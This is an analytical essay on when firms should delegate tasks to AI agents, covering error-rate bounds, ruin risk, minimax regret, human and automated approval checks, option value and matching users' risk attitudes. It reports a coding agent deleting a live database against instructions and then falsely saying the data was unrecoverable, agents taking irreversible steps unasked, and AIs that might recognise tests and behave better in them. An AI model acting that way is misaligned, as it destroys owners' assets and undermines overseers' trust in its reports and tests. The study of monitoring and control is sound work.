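Taleb and colleagues dismiss this objection for genetically modified crops. They compare adopting the crops to avert famine with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, and point to safer ways of feeding people. That is a good reply when safer alternatives exist, but not when every option could end in ruin.

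*Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha, 2023) extends the rule of absolute priority to several possible catastrophes at once. If any one of them would end everything, the rule is to minimise the chance that at least one happens, whether through action or inaction. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* similarly treats precaution as a matter of degree and warns that prioritising some risks involves trade-offs with others.

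Suppose the firm has a 4% yearly chance of being driven out of business by competitors if it delegates nothing. Delegating 1,000 tasks halves that chance but adds a 1% chance of a ruinous AI error, for a total of about 3%. Delegating all 10,000 removes the competitive threat but adds a 9.5% chance of a ruinous error. No option meets a 1% cap, but under Roy's original rule the firm would still delegate 1,000 tasks, because that option has the lowest total risk. A firm that capped only the risk from AI, at 0.1%, would delegate about 100 tasks and could have a total risk close to 4%.

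## What if nobody knows how likely the failure is?

The break-even rule and the ruin budget both require an error rate. So far, the firm in the running case has known that its rate is 1 in 100,000. A real firm would have to estimate the rate, usually from a record of past tasks. If the error is very rare, that record will probably contain no examples of it.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose an AI completes n independent tasks without a serious error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper bound:

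upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. Medical researchers call its approximation the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the same formula to calculate that it takes 29 clean trials to show that the error rate is below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

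The next table gives the figures for the running case. Delegation breaks even on average at an error rate of 1 in 20,000.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed | Time at 10,000 tasks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 6 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 years |

A single year without a failure only rules out failure rates above about 1 in 3,300. At that rate, the firm would have a 95% chance of ruin the following year.

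A good AI can also fail such a test. If its true error rate is 1 in 10 million, a tenth of what the last row allows, it has a 26% chance of making at least one error in three million trials. The firm could save time by running many copies at once in a test environment where errors do no harm. But at $1 a trial, the full test would cost $3 million, which is more than the firm's capital.

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods would require an impractical amount of testing to measure the reliability of software on which lives depend. Models that project how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs did not solve this problem.

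### When old trials stop counting

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the work the AI will do later. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns against counting invoices from one supplier's template as independent trials. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 invoices without an error, but they come from only 50 templates, and it gets each template either always right or always wrong. The record then amounts to 50 trials, and the upper bound is about 6% of templates instead of 0.03% of invoices.

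Someone also has to notice the errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises that when a study reports no serious side effects from a drug, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. An AI's record can likewise show no errors because nobody has checked its work.

A new model version makes the old record even weaker evidence. If the developer replaces the model every four months, the firm sees at most about 3,300 tasks from each version, so the upper bound on each version's failure rate never falls below about 1 in 1,100. The firm can count earlier versions' tasks only if it assumes that the new version is no worse. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* assumes this for every task, and acknowledges that without this assumption, slow adoption could be the right response to the risk.

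Repeated testing also makes a clean record more likely to occur by chance. Suppose a developer tests an AI until it makes an error, patches it and starts the count again. If the patches don't change the error rate, and that rate is exactly at the limit, each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a clean record, and ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next task will produce a new kind of failure, since developers can often fix the failures they have seen. A developer can check the upper bound on this chance after every test and stop as soon as it is low enough, and the bound will still be valid. The method was tested on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, which included 538 types of failure. It took about 3,000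 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%, which is still far too high for a failure that could ruin a firm.

The method also works if the mix of tasks changes, as long as the tester knows how it has changed and the change is not too extreme. But Li and colleagues call the problem hopeless if the failure rate can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, because past trials then contain no information about future ones.

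Some disasters require several steps, and evaluators often test each step separately. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps, such as an AI setting up its own infrastructure. In their example, the AI tries each step ten times and never succeeds. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts at individual steps. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that 1% limit for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that each step is no easier in real use than in the test, which the test can't confirm.

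### Three rules that need no probabilities

A firm that can't estimate the error rate can still list the possible outcomes. The next table reduces a year of the running case to two possibilities, with results in millions of dollars. An AI is "safe" here if it makes no ruinous error during the year.

| | AI is safe | AI is unsafe | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | +1 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
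| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Maximin compares only the worst results, so the firm abstains. It would still abstain if a safe AI saved $1 billion.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule in 1951. The chooser gives the best result a weight w and the worst result the remaining weight, 1 − w. Delegating then scores

w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−2) = 3w − 2

Abstaining scores zero, so the firm delegates if w is more than two thirds. The weight expresses optimism and is not an estimate of how likely the AI is to be safe. The rule therefore gives the same score to an option that goes well in 99 situations out of 100 and one that goes badly in 99, if their best and worst results are the same.

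Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in the same year, measures regret as the gap between a result and the best one available in the same situation, and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Abstaining misses $1 million if the AI is safe, while delegating loses $2 million if it is unsafe, so the firm abstains. With only these two options, the rule gives the same answer as expected value would if the AI were equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

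The answer changes if the firm can limit how much of its capital the AI can reach, and the savings shrink in proportion. Let f be the share exposed. The firm's regret is 1 − f if the AI is safe and 2f if it isn't. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

1 − f = 2f, so f = 1/3

The firm therefore exposes one third of its capital, about $667,000. It gains about $333,000 if the AI is safe, and survives with about $1.33 million if it isn't. Under maximin it would expose nothing, and under the Hurwicz rule it would expose either everything or nothing, depending on w. The economist Charles Manski has similarly used minimax regret to argue for dividing patients between two treatments when nobody knows which is better.

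A firm using any of these rules still has to put a value on ruin. If bankruptcy also destroyed future earnings worth $10 million, a firm choosing between full delegation and none would delegate only if its Hurwicz weight were above 92%. The one-third exposure would stay the same, because the firm would survive an error at that level.

### Menu dependence

Suppose a vendor offers a third option, in which the AI also trades with borrowed money that the owners guarantee. This option gains $5 million if the AI is safe and loses $6 million if it isn't.

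| | AI is safe | AI is unsafe | Regret if safe | Regret if unsafe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | +1 | −2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Delegate and borrow | +5 | −6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Ordinary delegation now has the smallest maximum regret, so the firm switches from abstaining to delegating, even though it doesn't take the vendor's offer and the other two options haven't changed. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule avoid this problem because they score each option on its own results.

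Defenders reply that the rule is meant to measure missed opportunities. Before the offer, abstaining could cost the firm at most $1 million in missed gains, and now it could cost $5 million. Manski has also argued that making a good choice from the options people actually have matters much more than being consistent with choices from hypothetical lists.

That is a reasonable answer when the list of options is fixed. It is less convincing when someone else can change the list, because a vendor could sell a risky product by advertising a riskier one that nobody buys. The firm can protect itself by leaving out any option it would never accept, such as guaranteeing the AI's debts, but it needs another rule to identify those options.

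### An AI whose aims are unknown

An AI can also be unsafe because it works against the delegator. The framework of Herrmann, Levinstein and their co-authors uses probabilities to represent this risk, but in *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) assume that the delegator has no probabilities to use. In their model, the AI is either aligned and does as much good as it can, or misaligned and does as much harm as it can.

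Their main example is a hospital that must decide which patients should have a risky procedure. Treating a patient who benefits is worth +1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating anyone is worth 0. The hospital knows what share of each age group would benefit but not which patients. The hospital can give the AI more data and let it choose the patients, while fixing the number it may choose from each group.

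Suppose there are 1,000 patients over 75, of whom 10% would benefit. Without the AI, the hospital treats none of them and scores 0. If it lets the AI choose 100 patients, the best case is +100 and the worst is −100. Without the 100-patient limit, a misaligned AI could treat all 900 patients who wouldn't benefit.

Among 1,000 patients aged 40 to 75, 700 would benefit from treatment. If each treated patient who benefits counts as +1 and each who doesn't counts as −1, treating everyone scores +400. If the AI chooses 700 patients to treat, the best possible score is +700. In the worst case it picks all 300 who wouldn't benefit, but the other 400 must be patients who would, so the score is still +100. Relying on the AI could therefore score up to 300 points more or less than treating everyone.

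Fudenberg and Liang prove that this one-for-one exchange holds for every group when nothing limits what the AI's inputs can reveal about who will benefit. Among the efficient choices, any gain in the best case then brings an equal loss in the worst case. A hospital that takes a weighted average of the two cases, as Hurwicz proposed, should rely on the AI fully if the best case gets more than half the weight and ignore it otherwise, because partial reliance never gives a higher average.

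The slope depends on the assumption that a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good. If it did twice as much harm, relying on the AI for patients over 75 would risk 200 to gain 100, the same ratio as in the firm's table.

The hospital can get a better trade-off between the best and worst cases by restricting the data it gives the AI. Suppose 40 out of 100 patients would benefit. With unrestricted data, the AI chooses 40 patients, for a best case of +40 and a worst case of −40. Now suppose the hospital supplies only data that can't identify any patient as having less than a 20% chance of benefiting, and lets the AI choose 25 patients. At best, all 25 benefit, for a score of +25. At worst, the AI picks patients with a 20% chance, so 5 benefit and 20 don't, for a score of −15. The best case is 15 points lower than with unrestricted data, but the worst case is 25 points higher.

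A very cautious hospital should start with the groups whose success rate is closest to the point at which treatment becomes worthwhile, here 50%. In those groups, the hospital's own information is the least help in deciding whether to treat. If it also chooses the data optimally, the paper's formulas give the following limits:

| Age group | Share who benefit | Rely on the AI if the worst case has a weight below |
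|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 52% | 96% |
| 40–75 | 70% | 71% |
| Over 75 | 10% | 56% |

The 2025 version of *Friend or Foe* describes another way to limit the damage, by restricting what the AI is told. If it receives only an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the rest, and few patients need treatment, a misaligned AI can cause at most that 1% to be treated wrongly.

These safeguards work because each patient is a small part of the total. In the running case, a misaligned AI needs only one action to ruin the firm, so limiting the number of actions would hardly help. The break-even success rate is also much higher for the firm's tasks, at 99.995%, than for the hospital's patients, at 50%. In the model, the AI is either perfectly helpful or perfectly hostile, and there is only one decision, so the delegator can't learn from the results. This makes the model more useful to someone who fears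 sabotage than to someone who fears ordinary mistakes.

### Delegating on a cautious estimate

A firm with some evidence doesn't have to assume the worst. Under the cautious threshold in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a user delegates a task only if

estimated error + k × uncertainty ≤ tolerated error

The user can add k times the uncertainty to the AI's estimated error and delegate only if the total is within the error they tolerate. This total is an upper confidence bound, and a larger k makes the user more cautious. Suppose the tolerated error is 5% and k is 2. The AI's estimated error is 3% on invoices, with an uncertainty of half a percentage point, and 2% on contracts, with an uncertainty of two points. The totals are 4% and 6%, so the user delegates invoices and keeps contracts, even though the AI's estimated error is lower on contracts.

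The firm in the running case could use the 3/n bound as its cautious estimate. It would then delegate after 60,000 trials without a failure, when the upper bound falls to the break-even rate.

A user who follows this rule and never delegates contracts gets no new evidence about how well the AI handles them, so the uncertainty stays high. A later version of the AI might handle contracts very well without the user finding out. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* calls this the abstention trap. The user can escape it by deliberately testing the AI, and in the model they learn fastest by testing the tasks they are least sure about. Learning still takes longer for varied, open-ended work than for a narrow workflow with standard templates, where the user can learn about many similar tasks from one result.

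### Evidence of unknown quality

Tests can be unreliable too. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) ask what someone should believe when they don't know how informative their data are. The paper applies minimax regret to beliefs, where regret is the loss from holding a different belief from someone who saw the same data and knew how informative they were.

In the simplest case, the chooser starts with even odds and receives one favourable signal, which may be worthless, perfect or anything in between. If the loss from a wrong belief is the square of the error, the belief that minimises the largest regret is 75%, halfway between 50%, which is right if the signal is worthless, and 100%, which is right if it is perfect. A maximin chooser would ignore the signal and stay at 50%, because the worst case is always that the signal is worthless.

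That belief would change the firm's decision. In the two-outcome table, delegating loses $500,000 on average at even odds but gains $250,000 at a 75% chance of success. The firm would therefore delegate after one good report from a tester it knew nothing about, which seems too bold for a bet that could end the business.

With more data, the rule becomes too cautious instead. Che and colleagues show that the chooser eventually learns the truth if the signals are even slightly informative, but treats a large sample as weaker evidence than it is. The chooser's error shrinks exponentially with the square root of the sample size, rather than with the sample size itself, as it would for someone who knew the data's quality. If the constants were the same, the chooser would need 10,000 observations to do as well as that person does with 100.

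This example assumes that signals can be uninformative but never systematically misleading. An AI that recognises tests and behaves better in them would violate that assumption.

### When a prior is better

A Bayesian gives each possible error rate a starting probability, called a prior, and updates it as evidence arrives. A careless prior can be worse than none. Suppose the firm treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, although nobody thinks a commercial AI is as likely to ruin its owner on half its tasks as on almost none. Even after 10,000 clean tasks, the firm would calculate a 50% chance of ruin over the next 10,000.

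Suppose instead that records from similar systems suggest a 90% chance that the AI makes one ruinous error per million tasks, and a 10% chance that it has a defect and makes one per thousand. The average error rate is then about 1 in 10,000, twice the break-even rate, so the firm should not delegate yet. The 10% chance of a defect accounts for nearly all the expected loss.

The firm now runs 3,000 harmless tests, and all of them are clean. A defective AI had only a 5% chance of passing them all, so the probability of a defect falls from 10% to about 0.6%. The average error rate falls to about 1 in 150,000, and delegation pays on average. To reach the same decision from the 3/n bound alone, the firm would have needed 60,000 clean tests. A firm that accepts at most a 1% chance of ruin per year would need about 7,700, because after 3,000 tests its yearly chance of ruin is still about 1.5%.

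Using the prior is better here because it is based on experience with comparable systems and the decision doesn't depend on its exact numbers. If the initial chance of a defect were 20%, the firm would still delegate after 3,000 clean tests. With a prior, a vendor also couldn't change the decision by advertising an option that the firm rejects.

But if the firm thought there was a 50% chance of a subtler defect that caused one ruinous error in 2,000 tasks, the same tests would not be enough. When experts disagree that much about the prior and more testing can't settle it, limiting exposure, the minimax regret choice, is easier to defend than picking one expert's figure.

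The prior must also include the possibility that the tests fail to detect a defect. If a defective AI could recognise the tests and behave well in them, it would pass as easily as a sound one. The 3,000 clean results would then leave the chance of a defect at 10%, and the firm should still not delegate.

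## Can checks, limits and delay make delegation acceptable?

The firm in the running case can modify its tasks as well as accept or refuse them as they stand. A backup or a spending limit reduces the harm from an error, a check makes an error less likely, and a delay may bring better information. Some of these measures also remove the conflict between the rules.

### Making errors survivable

Suppose the firm keeps backups that turn a $2 million error into a $50,000 repair. The expected loss falls from $20 to 50 cents per task, and several errors in one year would not bankrupt the firm. Expected value, the growth rule and a 1% ruin budget now all favour delegating all 10,000 tasks. So does minimax regret, because missing $1 million in savings is far worse than paying for one repair. Only maximin might still rule out delegation, since an error on the first task could lead the firm to stop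 using the AI and end the year $50,000 down.

But if restoring from the backup fails one time in ten, the firm still has a 1% yearly chance of ruin. Some effects also can't be undone by any backup. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of incidents, describes agents that responded to a request for information by taking an action with consequences. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that restoring a file does not retract a software release, and advises planning the recovery for each type of action before deployment. Few systems seem to do this. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, rollback is the rarest capability in such systems, especially for outside effects such as payments.

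A spending limit can help where a backup can't. Suppose the bank blocks the agent's payments once they total $200,000, until a person renews the limit. One error then costs the firm at most a tenth of its capital. This is one way to risk only a fraction of capital, as the growth rule recommends.

Such limits should not depend on the agent obeying instructions. Yan and colleagues describe how Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. An agent with access only to a test copy could not have deleted the original. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that in 45 of 81 incidents, control failed through the same means that people used to instruct the agent.

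### What a check is worth

Now suppose that errors remain ruinous but the firm can buy a check that reviews every action before it takes effect. If the check catches a share c of ruinous errors, then

chance of ruin = 1 − (1 − p × (1 − c))^n

The next table shows the results for one year, before the firm pays for the check.

| Share of errors caught | Chance of ruin with all 10,000 tasks | Average gain with all 10,000 tasks | Tasks allowed by a 1% cap | Average gain under the cap |
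|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | $761,000 | 1,005 | $80,000 |
| 83% | 1.7% | $958,000 | 5,911 | $568,000 |
| 90% | 1.0% | $975,000 | 10,000 | $975,000 |

A firm that maximises expected value would pay up to $214,000 a year for the 90% check, or about $21 per task. A firm with a 1% cap would pay up to $895,000, or about $90 per task, because the check lets it delegate ten times as much work.

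Raising the catch rate from 83% to 90% is worth $17,000 a year to the first firm and $407,000 to the second, which would otherwise have to turn down about 4,000 tasks.

Even so, the two firms often make the same choice. If the 90% check costs $100,000 a year, both buy it and delegate everything. But if it costs $500,000, the first firm delegates everything without the check, while the second still buys it.

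Counting the firm's lost future removes most of the remaining difference. If ruin costs $12 million in total, as it did earlier at a 10% discount rate, delegating without a check loses $20 per task on average. With the 90% check, it gains $88 per task. A firm that maximises expected value would then pay up to $88 per task for the check, almost as much as the firm with the cap would.

### How often people review what agents do

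In the largest study of this question, published in February 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message). Of these, 0.8% appeared irreversible, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%).

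The study also covered Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder work that needs more correction.

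These figures cover only one company's customers, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. It also could not distinguish real actions from tests, or follow an agent from one action to the next. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action can be much higher than the share of actions that are irreversible. For example, if each task takes 20 actions and 0.8% of actions are irreversible and spread at random, about 15% of tasks include at least one.

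Selective approval is practical because few actions are irreversible. At 20 actions per task, the firm's AI would take 200,000 actions a year. Approving all of them would require about 800 decisions per working day, compared with about six for the irreversible ones alone.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this kind of selective approval on recorded agent runs. Their software required approval in all 29 runs where they could link an attack to a particular action. A simpler rule that only separated reading from writing required approval in 18 of them. The software added nine approval points across 1,209 harmless runs.

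It may be unwise to let agents decide when to ask. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures reported by users, 4.2% of reports were about agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking, and 1.2% were about agents asking needlessly. But users may be more likely to report a serious mistake than an unnecessary question.

Practice has changed since the February study. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. In August, Anthropic began replacing the prompts with an automated check in new sessions on most of its subscription plans. Across the wider economy, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% can audit every action.

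### How well people and machines check

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and an automated check missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions. With so few actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In the running case, the yearly chance of ruin would then be between 0.9% and 3%, so the firm could not tell whether it was within a 1% cap.

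By August, users were accepting 97% of prompts. Anthropic also reported a larger test, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the overall rates applied to the firm's ruinous errors, human approval would lower the yearly chance of ruin from 9.5% to 8.3%, and the automated check would lower it to 1.1%.

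Adding the testers to the automated check would hardly help. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, which raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the automated check's, they would have caught about 16. A firm that multiplies the miss rates of two checks may therefore overestimate its safety.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a business owner would. The company still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

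People do better in some settings. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players caught about two thirds of the threats. But about 34% of the commands they saw were threats, and they knew the game was testing them. In the running case, a reviewer would see only one ruinous error in 100,000 tasks, or one every ten years.

This suggests asking people less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The difference suggests that people read plans more carefully, though a rejected plan is not necessarily dangerous.

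### The value of waiting

Checks and limits apply once delegation begins, but a firm can also delay the decision. Two papers showed why delay can be worthwhile even for someone indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible land development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often.

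Suppose a firm is considering closing its customer support department and giving the work to an AI. It could not rebuild the department, so the decision would bind it for the next two years. There is a 70% chance that the AI is good and gains the firm $100,000 a year, and a 30% chance that it is bad and loses the firm $200,000 a year. After one year, the firm will be able to learn from other firms' experience whether the AI is good.

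If the firm acts now, it gains $10,000 a year on average, or $20,000 over two years. If it waits, it gains nothing in the first year, but in the second it can choose to adopt the AI only if the AI is good. Its average gain is then 70% of $100,000, or $70,000. The firm should therefore wait, even though acting now would also make money on average.

The option value is the benefit of being able to choose after the news arrives:

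option value = average result of choosing after the news − best average result of choosing before it

Here it is $70,000 − $10,000 = $60,000. Waiting costs the firm the $10,000 it would have gained on average in the first year, so the net benefit of waiting is $50,000. If the firm can't wait, it should adopt the AI if the chance that the AI is bad is below 33%. If it can wait, it should adopt immediately only if that chance is below 20%.

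This argument does not require any dislike of risk. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that it is mathematically equivalent to the value investors place on being able to postpone an investment. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996), people who expected more information chose more reversible positions. However, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that this effect can fail for people who strongly prefer to keep their benefits steady over time.

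Waiting is worthwhile only if it is likely enough to bring useful information. In the example, the firm should act now unless the chance of learning whether the AI is good is more than 1 in 6. OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise says that delay gains nothing if further information cannot reduce the uncertainty. Arrow and Fisher also thought that irreversible actions could be justified. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote them as saying that irreversibility reduces the benefits, which people should then weigh against the costs as usual.

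The firm in the running case already knows its AI's error rate, so it can't learn anything about that AI by waiting, but it could wait for a better one. Suppose one ten times as reliable will be available in a year. Over two years, waiting for it yields $975,000 on average. Delegating now and switching later yields about $1.64 million on average, even after allowing for the chance that the firm doesn't survive the first year, so delegating now is better on average. But if ruin costs $12 million, the first year of delegation loses about $190,000 on average, and the firm should wait.

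### When only use brings information

In the support example, the firm learns from other firms. If every firm waits for the others to go first, nobody learns. Fisher and Hanemann use the term "dependent learning" for cases where the information comes only from taking the action itself, and they agree that this strengthens the case for doing some of it. Their example is drilling exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore site contains oil.

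*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, by the economist Gans (2024), applies this idea to AI. In the model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of activity that uses AI, so if all activity uses AI, any harm is discovered within one period. If society can then reverse course, adopting AI quickly may be right even when the first period is expected to lose money.

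Suppose instead that the support firm can reverse its decision, but can learn about the AI only by using it. Full use gains $10,000 on average in the first year and another $70,000 in the second, when the firm keeps the AI only if it is good. The total is $80,000, compared with nothing if the firm waits. The firm should now adopt the AI as long as the chance that it is bad is below 50%. (A sign error in the 2024 draft makes the general threshold too high.) If adoption can't be reversed, partial use can be better in Gans's model, because full use would make all the damage permanent.

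In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) favour gradual adoption. Gans attributes the disagreement to their assumption that society learns about harms over time, whether or not it uses the technology. Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Researchers can study some failures in a laboratory, but others appear only when many people use a system in unexpected ways.

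The value of a small trial depends on how quickly it reveals problems. If using the AI for 5% of the support work were enough to show whether it was good, the trial would be worth almost as much as full information. Under Gans's assumption, however, the trial would have only a 5% chance of exposing a bad AI. A year without bad news would lower the estimated chance that the AI is bad only from 30% to 29%.

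Trials are even less useful for rare, ruinous errors. If the true error rate were 1 in 100,000, a live trial of 500 tasks would have a 0.5% chance of ruining the firm and would otherwise reveal almost nothing.

### Taking back control

A firm that has begun to delegate can use recent mistakes as a warning. Yan and colleagues ask when a person should take over from an agent and when the agent should resume. They start from the idea that errors may cluster. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the results of that edit may then lead it to another wrong diagnosis.

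They model this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily makes further incidents more likely. In its simplest form,

current rate = normal rate + sum over past incidents of a × e^(−b × time since the incident)

where a is the size of the increase and b is how quickly it fades.

Including past incidents modestly improved prediction in both datasets, one of 163 coding sessions and the other of 950 runs of multi-step tasks. In the coding sessions, the improvement in predicting when the 52 test incidents occurred was roughly equivalent to rating each incident 20% more likely. Better prediction does not prove that one error causes the next, because a difficult task can cause both.

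Yan and colleagues then trained a program to decide when to switch control between a person and an AI, and tested it only in simulation. The score combined the quality of the work with penalties for risk, supervision and handovers, and higher was better. Starting with the AI in control, the program scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. Starting with the person in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for leaving the person in control throughout. A version that ignored the timing of past incidents also started with the person in control and scored −97.2, worse than never handing over.

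The best amount of supervision varied widely with the simulation's settings. When the AI started in control, the person was in charge 46% of the time under the standard settings, but less than 1% of the time if past errors had half as much influence on new ones. The simulation also assumed that checking reduces clustering and that the supervisor notices incidents at once, neither of which is certain in practice.

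Switching back to people can prevent ruin only if smaller errors come first. Suppose that 1,000 of the firm's 10,000 tasks come soon after a minor mistake, and that these tasks account for half of the year's risk of a ruinous error. If people do them instead, the firm gives up $100,000 in savings, and its yearly chance of ruin falls from 9.5% to 4.9%. Taking back 1,000 tasks at random would lower it only to 8.6%. The change leaves expected value roughly the same, because the error rate on the riskier tasks is 1 in 20,000, the break-even rate, but a firm that wants to limit its chance of ruin has a clear reason to make it.

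## Whose attitude to risk should the AI act on?

Checks and limits narrow what an AI agent can do, but the agent still chooses among the remaining actions. If it weighs risks differently from its owner, it can get every fact right and make a choice the owner would have rejected.

Suppose the firm with $2 million lets an agent choose between two deals. The first gains $300,000 for certain. The second has an 80% chance of gaining $1 million and a 20% chance of losing the whole $2 million, for an average gain of $400,000. An agent that maximises expected value takes the second deal. An owner who accepts at most a 1% chance of ruin would reject it, and an owner with square-root utility would pay up to $80,000 to avoid it. For the owner with square-root utility, getting the second deal instead of the first is as bad as taking the first and then losing $380,000.

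An agent can also be too cautious. An investor with an equal share in 1,000 such firms, whose deals are independent, would want every agent to take the second deal. Cautious agents would cost the firms an average of $100,000 each.

### Matching the user

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) argues that an agent needs to know its user's attitude to risk as well as the user's goals. In the paper's example, Nate and Kate both like a new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new one. Nate tries the new restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would treat them the same way, so it could not please both.

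Most people are more like Kate. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite an experiment by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, who offered people ten choices between a safer lottery, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payout would pick the safer lottery four times and then switch. Across the conditions tested, 56% to 81% of participants switched later than that, and 6% to 15% switched earlier. Hans Binswanger offered farmers in India lotteries whose prizes sometimes exceeded a month's income. Nearly all of the farmers were cautious, and they were more cautious when the stakes were higher.

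The report compares several formal theories of this caution. Risk-weighted expected utility, described earlier, gives better outcomes less weight than their probabilities. Weighted-linear utility gives each outcome a weight that depends on how good it is, then takes a weighted average. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, measures gains and losses from a starting point and counts losses more heavily than gains. The next table applies each theory to the firm's second deal, with simple settings chosen for illustration.

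| Theory | Setting | Value of the second deal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | None needed | $400,000 |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | Square the chance of the better outcome | −$80,000 |
| Weighted-linear utility | Give the loss twice the weight of the gain | $0 |
| Prospect theory | Count each dollar lost as two, leave probabilities alone | $0 |

The three cautious theories all favour the sure $300,000, so the owner can see that the agent chose badly without settling which theory is correct. Clatterbuck and colleagues likewise advise developers not to treat any of the theories as the correct one when fitting an AI to its user.

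How closely the AI should match the user's attitude to risk depends on its role. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents, which represent a person, from off-the-shelf tools, which only have to produce good results. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name is a proxy, and should take the risks that person would take. For a tool, the developer could offer a few versions, as pension providers offer conservative, moderate and aggressive funds, and publish a track record for each. Users of a cautious travel assistant, for example, might miss fewer flights but wait longer at airports.

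Track records work well for missed flights, which happen often enough to be counted. The firm in the running case would learn very little from a track record, because ruinous errors are rare.

To match a person's attitude to risk, an AI also has to know which of their attitudes to match. Someone who plays safe with every investment may reach retirement with far too little money, a risk they also wanted to avoid. And if someone hates being late, their self-driving car may speed to get them there on time.

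### A cautious default

Developers often don't know a user's attitude to risk, or have to build one system for many users. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that anyone choosing for another person should then assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but can have the belts repaired and arrive late without asking, even if all the passengers would have preferred to skip the repair.

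Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts the harm of a loss but not the harm of a missed gain. A client whose adviser is too timid also loses a chance at higher returns. They argue that treating a loss as worse than a missed gain already assumes a strong aversion to risk.

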